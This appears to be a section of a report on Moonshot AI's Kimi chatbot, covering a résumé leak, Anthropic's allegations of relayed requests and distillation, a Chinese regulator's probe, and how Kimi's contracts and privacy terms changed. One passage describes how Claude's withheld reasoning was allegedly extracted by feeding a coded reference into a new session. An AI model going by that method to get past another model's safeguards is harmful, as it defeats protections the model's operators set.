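In April 2026, a blogger reported a leak of the kind of document in the example. The blogger said Kimi had sent them a stranger's résumé with a name, phone number and email address, according to *Kimi*, a page of news about the chatbot on the Chinese technology site DoNews. Moonshot AI called it an AI hallucination, meaning the model had made the content up, and did not explain further when people questioned this. *Kimi AI Model Leaks User Resume Data, Causing Privacy Breach in China*, an entry in the OECD's international database of AI incidents, describes the details as verified and legal action as under way. But the summary is AI-written and gives no information on who verified the details or how.

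If the details did belong to a real person, hallucination is a poor explanation. A model can invent a convincing résumé, but it is very unlikely to match a real person's name, phone number and career by chance. It is more plausible that the system mixed up two users' files, which would mean the company failed to keep accounts separate, or that the model memorised the résumé during training. A memorised résumé could have come from a public web page, but if it came from another user's upload, de-identification had failed.

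Evidence that the stranger uploaded the résumé to Kimi would make a public web page a less likely source. DoNews reported that the upload record could no longer be preserved. Moonshot AI's logs might still settle the question, but the company has an obvious stake in the answer.

The incident happened before today's policy took effect, so an earlier version applied. Under the current policy, a file mix-up would violate the promise in section 6.1 to protect data from unauthorised access. Section 6.4 would also require the company to tell the affected person promptly and report the incident to regulators. Describing such an incident as a hallucination avoids both duties, because invented data does not belong to a real person.

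### Requests allegedly relayed to Claude

The most serious allegation comes from Anthropic, an American competitor of Moonshot AI that makes the Claude models. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, Anthropic accuses Moonshot AI of silently forwarding customers' requests to Claude and presenting Claude's answers as Kimi's. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests in one ten-day period from 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. The average was about 56 requests per account, few enough for an account to pass for an ordinary user's.

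Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot AI saved at least some of these exchanges to train its own models, a practice called distillation. Moonshot AI bans Kimi's users from building competing models with the chatbot without permission. Claude normally returns a coded reference in place of its full reasoning. By Anthropic's account, Moonshot AI saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into the full reasoning. Anthropic attributes more than 23 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to the whole distillation campaign, but this total includes material that Moonshot AI obtained in ways other than relaying customer requests.

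Anthropic gives two examples of what the requests contained. A user it believes was linked to the Chinese military uploaded surveillance footage of one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. An engineer working on a system for a large state-owned company revealed internal code and valid passwords or keys from several Chinese companies.

Anthropic was well placed to see what reached Claude but less able to see what Moonshot AI's customers saw on their screens. Outsiders cannot check how it linked the accounts to Moonshot AI, and it has a commercial interest in the dispute. 林 (2026) pointed out in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* that Anthropic is both the accuser and Claude's supplier, and reported that Moonshot AI had declined to comment to Bloomberg.

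Anthropic's account is inconsistent about whether Moonshot AI told customers that it was sending their requests to another company. Anthropic does not know whether it did, yet writes that the engineer "had no way of knowing". If Moonshot AI had properly notified customers and they had agreed, the case against it under its own privacy terms would be much weaker.

It is also unclear which contract applied. Anthropic does not say which Kimi product was involved or when the ten days fell. It says the campaign ran from May to July, before the current Privacy Policy took effect on 4 August. Many of the conversations that it accuses Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Xiaomi of feeding into Claude came through outside services that pass requests to different companies' models, so some of the people affected may never have accepted the consumer Privacy Policy.

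If Moonshot AI did the same today to someone using the Kimi app in mainland China, without notice or consent, it would most clearly breach section 5.1, which forbids sending personal information abroad without separate consent. The company would have difficulty arguing that Claude was just another contractor under section 4.1, because contractors must follow Moonshot AI's instructions and the Privacy Policy, and Anthropic could hardly have agreed to that for accounts whose real operator was hidden from it. A complaint could also cite clause 3.2 of the User Agreement, which commits Moonshot AI to protecting data security and personal information.

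Since 2021, China's Personal Information Protection Law has required companies that send people's data abroad to tell them who will receive it and to get their separate consent. If the relays contained personal information from people in mainland China and the company did neither, it would probably have broken the law, whatever its policy said at the time.

### The regulator's investigation

The CAC is investigating Moonshot AI and DeepSeek over the alleged transfers, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, which cited people with knowledge of the matter. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026), summarising The Information's article, said the regulator had summoned all seven companies that Anthropic accused, then focused on these two because of the examples in Anthropic's report. Sputnik, a Russian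 state news agency, citing the Western press, added that officials had visited both companies' offices and questioned executives and staff to assess how serious the leak was. The government reportedly feared that sensitive military, police and business data had become visible to the Americans.

The investigation does not independently confirm Anthropic's report, which prompted it, but it does suggest that the regulator found the allegations credible enough to pursue. The reported concern is mainly about state and commercial secrets, so a finding on those grounds might be of little help to an ordinary user who wants to know where a résumé went. Stan reported that, as of 22 September, the investigation was still open, the regulator had not decided on any penalty, and neither company had commented publicly.

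## How the terms changed and how China and the rest of the world were separated

On 12 November 2026, two months after Anthropic published its allegations, Moonshot AI limited its User Agreement to users in mainland China and directed everyone else to kimi.ai. A Singapore company in the same group had already issued its own terms in January, and for most of the year either contract could plausibly have applied to a user abroad.

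### From the launch to the Singapore terms

Moonshot AI launched Kimi in October 2023 at kimi.moonshot.cn and later moved it to kimi.com. Copies of the agreements from 2023 to 2025 are hard to find, and without them it is impossible to tell which of today's clauses are original. Kimi's listing on Apple's Pakistani App Store links to a User Agreement and a Privacy Policy on the old site. Both links contain "v2", which may indicate an earlier wording or may just be part of the web page's numbering. The listing is stronger evidence that Moonshot AI gave at least some customers abroad a contract from its Chinese site.

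By early 2026 there was also a contract with Moonshot AI PTE. LTD., a company registered in Singapore, and its affiliates. This contract is Moonshot AI's *Terms of Service* (2026), called the Singapore terms below. Its title is almost the same as the English title of the User Agreement, so the two are easy to confuse.

| Date | Document or event |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Moonshot AI launches Kimi |
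| 3 November 2023 | Date of Kimi's generative AI filing |
| 21 January 2026 | The Singapore terms take effect |
| 3 July 2026 | The Extra Usage Rules take effect |
| 4 August 2026 | The previous User Agreement and the current Privacy Policy take effect |
| 24 August 2026 | Moonshot AI updates the Children's Privacy Policy |
| 10 September 2026 | Anthropic publishes its allegations |
| 12 November 2026 | The current User Agreement takes effect |

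### Foreign users before November

The August version of the User Agreement had no geographical limit, and the Singapore terms do not list the countries they cover. Kimi.com had customers abroad. Moonshot AI's *Kimi “New User First-Month Deal Bargain” Event Rules*, published on that site, offer a discount only to people outside mainland China. The site's help page *Extra Usage* gives the prepaid balance in US dollars, although the Extra Usage Rules set their limits in yuan. The event rules and the help page are undated but probably predate November, since foreign customers now go to kimi.ai.

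Using the service counts as acceptance under both contracts. A subscriber in Paris who used kimi.com in September might therefore have accepted both, though they name different companies, laws and courts. In a dispute, a judge or arbitrator would probably ask which text the subscriber saw at registration and which company took the money. There would be a good argument for applying the Singapore terms to someone who clicked through them and then paid in dollars, and for applying the Beijing contract to someone in Lahore who followed the App Store links.

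The November limit removes most of this doubt for new customers, but more remains for a foreign subscriber who stayed on kimi.com. Under clause 13.2 of the User Agreement, continued use means acceptance of the updated text, which excludes anyone outside mainland China. That subscriber could reasonably claim that the contract they originally accepted still governs the months they have already paid for.

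The limit depends on where the user is, so Moonshot AI sends people in Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, which are outside the mainland, to kimi.ai. Read literally, the limit would also exclude a Shanghai subscriber from the agreement during a week's holiday in Tokyo, which Moonshot AI is unlikely to have intended.

### What changed between August and November

The kimi.com addresses of the August and November texts differ only in one capital letter, so anyone who follows an old link can easily read the wrong version. Most of the wording is the same in both.

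| Part of the User Agreement | Change in November |
|---|---|
| Scope | Limited to users in mainland China, with others directed to kimi.ai |
| 4.3(b) | New ban on aiding genocide, war crimes and terrorism |
| Bans on illegal and harmful content | "Copy" added to the forbidden acts |
| 4.8 | New rules on export controls and sanctions, and a ban on military use |
| 4.9 | New duties for users who gather information on third parties |
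| 9.5 | New clause making users responsible for operations they perform in Kimi |
| Lists of illegal and harmful content | No change to the items |
| 5.3, the training licence | No change |
| 12, governing law and court | No change |

Moonshot AI also edited the clauses on records kept after an account closes (2.3), AI labels (6.2 and 6.3) and uploads containing minors' information (11.3). Clause 9.3(e) now disclaims any warranty that Output obtained through "malicious inducement" will reflect the company's views.

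The word "copy" brings the content bans closer to their source, since Article 6 of the 2020 Provisions already forbade copying illegal information. It matters most when the user already has the forbidden text. Under the August wording, an archivist who photographed a banned pamphlet and asked Kimi to transcribe it could argue that the transcription created nothing new and that nobody had published anything. The current wording makes that argument much harder.

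Clause 4.3(b) overlaps with the older ban on terrorist content, but it concerns the user's purpose rather than the content of the text. A request for a list of fuel depots contains nothing illegal, but it could breach the clause if the user wants the list for an attack on civilians. The clause's vocabulary comes from international law, which is unusual in a contract that otherwise follows Chinese regulation closely. Genocide and war crimes do not appear in the lists that Moonshot AI copied from the 2020 Provisions.

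Clause 4.8 is more surprising, because Moonshot AI put rules on export controls, sanctions and military use into the mainland contract when its international terms, the Singapore terms of January, had none. Requiring Chinese users to comply with American sanctions would be delicate for a Beijing company, because China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids organisations and individuals to help carry out foreign countries' discriminatory measures against Chinese citizens and organisations. A Beijing court would probably be more willing to apply the clause to China's own export controls or to United Nations sanctions.

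The User Agreement's military ban also covers only the hosted service. An army unit can download K3's weights and run them on its own computers without a Kimi account. The licence for the weights would then govern its use, and Moonshot AI would have little chance of noticing a breach.

Clause 4.2 covers other people's details that a user submits to Kimi, and clause 4.9 extends the terms to details that a user asks Kimi to find. Now that Kimi can browse the web, a tenant could give it only a prospective landlord's name and ask for a profile. China's Personal Information Protection Law does not apply to individuals who handle information for personal or family affairs, so the contract may impose duties on the tenant that the law would not.

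### Responsibility for what Kimi does

Clause 9.5 matters most to people who use Kimi as an agent, which carries out tasks as well as answering questions. Moonshot AI makes users responsible for their Input and for "all operations you perform within the Service". It warns that actions taken in response to Input may contain errors or "may not execute as you expect", and that users should check an action independently before relying on it.

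This advice works for a draft but not for many of an agent's actions. If Kimi deletes the only copy of a contract while tidying a folder, or sends an email, checking afterward does not reverse the action. Users can protect themselves by making backups and limiting Kimi's permissions, but the clause does not require Kimi to ask for confirmation before taking a step that cannot be undone.

The wording is unclear about who bears the loss. The user is responsible for operations "you perform", but the user in this example asked for a tidy folder, not a deletion. Moonshot AI would reply that the deletion was an action taken in response to Input, and that it warns in the same clause that such actions may go wrong. Even if the user wins that point, clause 9.6 excludes liability for data loss. Under China's Civil Code, a company cannot exclude liability for property damage it causes intentionally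 or through gross negligence, but an ordinary software error would probably not qualify as either.

### Timing and possible reasons

Clause 13.2 gives only general reasons for updates, such as changes in law, policy, technology and product functions. Clause 9.5 fits well with a change in product functions, because Moonshot AI now sells several products that act on a user's computer or run continuously.

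Clauses 4.8 and 4.9 closely match Anthropic's example of the alleged military user and the surveillance footage, but the timing alone is weak evidence that the example prompted them. A company preparing for a Hong Kong listing would have reason to add such rules anyway, because lawyers and investors look for them. So would a company that hopes to sell abroad and needs foreign governments to trust it. The wish to sell abroad would also explain why the rules are in the mainland contract, since foreign governments worry mainly about use by China's military.

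The geographical split has an equally plausible commercial explanation. Moonshot AI already had a Singapore company, dollar prices and promotions for foreigners, and a separate website fits that arrangement. The split also extends beyond the chatbot, since Moonshot AI's developer help page, *Account & authentication*, directs developers to a separate kimi.ai console. The CAC's reported investigation into data leaving China may have made separation more attractive, but the Singapore terms predate it by eight months.

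### The mainland and Singapore terms compared

The Singapore terms are the best available guide to how Moonshot AI treats customers outside China, although the terms on kimi.ai since November may differ from the January text.

| Subject | User Agreement, November 2026 | Singapore terms, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Beijing Moonshot Technology Co., Ltd. | Moonshot AI PTE. LTD. and its affiliates |
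| Governing law | Mainland China | Singapore |
| Disputes | Negotiation, then a court in Beijing | Up to 60 days of negotiation, then arbitration in Singapore, in English |
| Deadline for claims | None in the contract | One year |
| Limit on the company's liability | Total fees paid | Fees for the previous 12 months or US$100, whichever is greater |
| If the company ends a subscription for its own reasons | Compensation under "the principle of fairness" | Pro-rata refund for website subscribers; the app store's policy for others |

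A free user abroad could recover up to $100, while a free user in Shanghai could recover nothing. But arbitration fees could easily exceed $100, so the higher limit may be worth little. The one-year deadline is also short, since Singapore law normally allows six years for a contract claim. Consumers in the European Union may be able to avoid some of these terms, because a company that targets their country generally cannot remove mandatory consumer protections by choosing foreign law.

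The lists of forbidden content differ much more. The Singapore terms ban terrorism, the sexual exploitation of children, harassment, fraud, incitement to hatred and deliberate deception about politics or public health. They do not mention socialist values, national honour, heroes and martyrs, gossip or kitsch, so a user in Oslo who asks for a comic monologue about a Chinese revolutionary hero breaks none of the specific rules.

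Chinese law could still apply through a general clause that requires users to obey the laws of their own jurisdiction, of "the location of other users" and of the places where Moonshot AI provides the service. Kimi has many users in Beijing, so on a literal reading the monologue in Oslo must comply with Chinese law on heroes and martyrs. An arbitrator might well reject such a broad reading, and since the November split the user can argue that people in Beijing use a different service. The company also keeps "sole discretion" to treat unlisted activities as abusive or unethical, and it may suspend accounts without notice, as it can in China.

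Another part of the list is modelled on the EU's AI Act. This part bans manipulative techniques, exploiting vulnerable people, social scoring, predicting crime from a person's profile, inferring emotions at work or school, real-time biometric identification by police, and building facial recognition databases without consent. These correspond to seven of the eight practices that Article 5 of the Act prohibited in its 2024 text. The eighth, which the list omits, is sorting people by biometric data to infer characteristics such as race or political opinions. The contract also allows emotion recognition for mental health support, while the Act's exception covers medical and safety reasons.

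The Singapore terms keep some of the mainland rules. They forbid using homophones and random characters to evade filters, a familiar concern in China but an unusual one in an English-language contract. They also ban removing AI labels, reverse engineering the models and developing competing products without authorisation.

Moonshot AI also based its refund terms partly on European consumer law. Buyers who ask for immediate access agree that they lose their right of withdrawal once the service begins. EU law permits this for digital content such as a downloaded film, but for a digital service the right normally lasts until the company has fully performed the contract or 14 days have passed. A chatbot subscription looks more like a service, so a European customer who cancelled after three days might still be entitled to most of their money back.

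### Foreign users' data and privacy rights

The choices about training are similar on both sides. The Singapore terms let the company use Input and Output to improve its services unless the user opts out by email. The terms do not include a promise to de-identify the material first, but Moonshot AI makes that promise on a kimi.ai help page, which also gives the same 30-day period for registering an opt-out.

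According to the same help page, users' data is stored in mainland China. The page is undated and may be older than the November terms, so Moonshot AI may since have moved foreign users' data. If it has not, foreign users have separate contracts but their data is still stored in China. Moonshot AI's version of the page on kimi.com is nearly identical, but only that version tells business customers how to ask for a data processing agreement, a contract that European law requires when one company handles personal data for another. Businesses abroad are most likely to need one.

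Deletion on the international site also follows Chinese law. Moonshot AI's *Account deletion & data removal*, another kimi.ai help page, cites China's Cybersecurity Law and Personal Information Protection Law as reasons for keeping some information after an account closes. The company may use that information only for statutory purposes such as "law-enforcement verification". The Singapore terms also allow retention where the law requires it, but their examples are transaction records, tax information and data relevant to disputes. A customer who read only those terms would probably not expect retained information to be used for a Chinese police request.

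The kimi.ai page on data usage refers readers to section 4.2 of the Kimi Privacy Policy for details about sharing, which is also the section on sharing in the Beijing company's policy. Foreign users may therefore have the same policy as mainland users, or one with the same numbering. The Beijing policy has no geographical limit but appears to have been written for mainland users. In section 5.1, the company promises not to provide personal information outside China without separate consent, but it would have to do so to correct a résumé for a user in Paris.

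Moonshot AI gives users the right to access, copy, correct and delete their information and to withdraw consent. Close relatives can exercise rights over a dead user's data unless the user arranged otherwise. The company promises to respond to complaints about infringed rights within 15 working days, slightly faster than the one month the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) normally allows for requests about personal data. The policy bases these rights on Chinese law and does not mention the GDPR, the right to complain to a data protection authority in the user's own country, or a representative in the EU.

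The GDPR can apply even though the policy does not mention it, because the law covers companies outside the EU that offer services to people there. A user in Paris could complain to the French regulator regardless of which contract they had accepted. Enforcing a decision would be harder, because the regulator has no enforcement powers in Beijing or Singapore.
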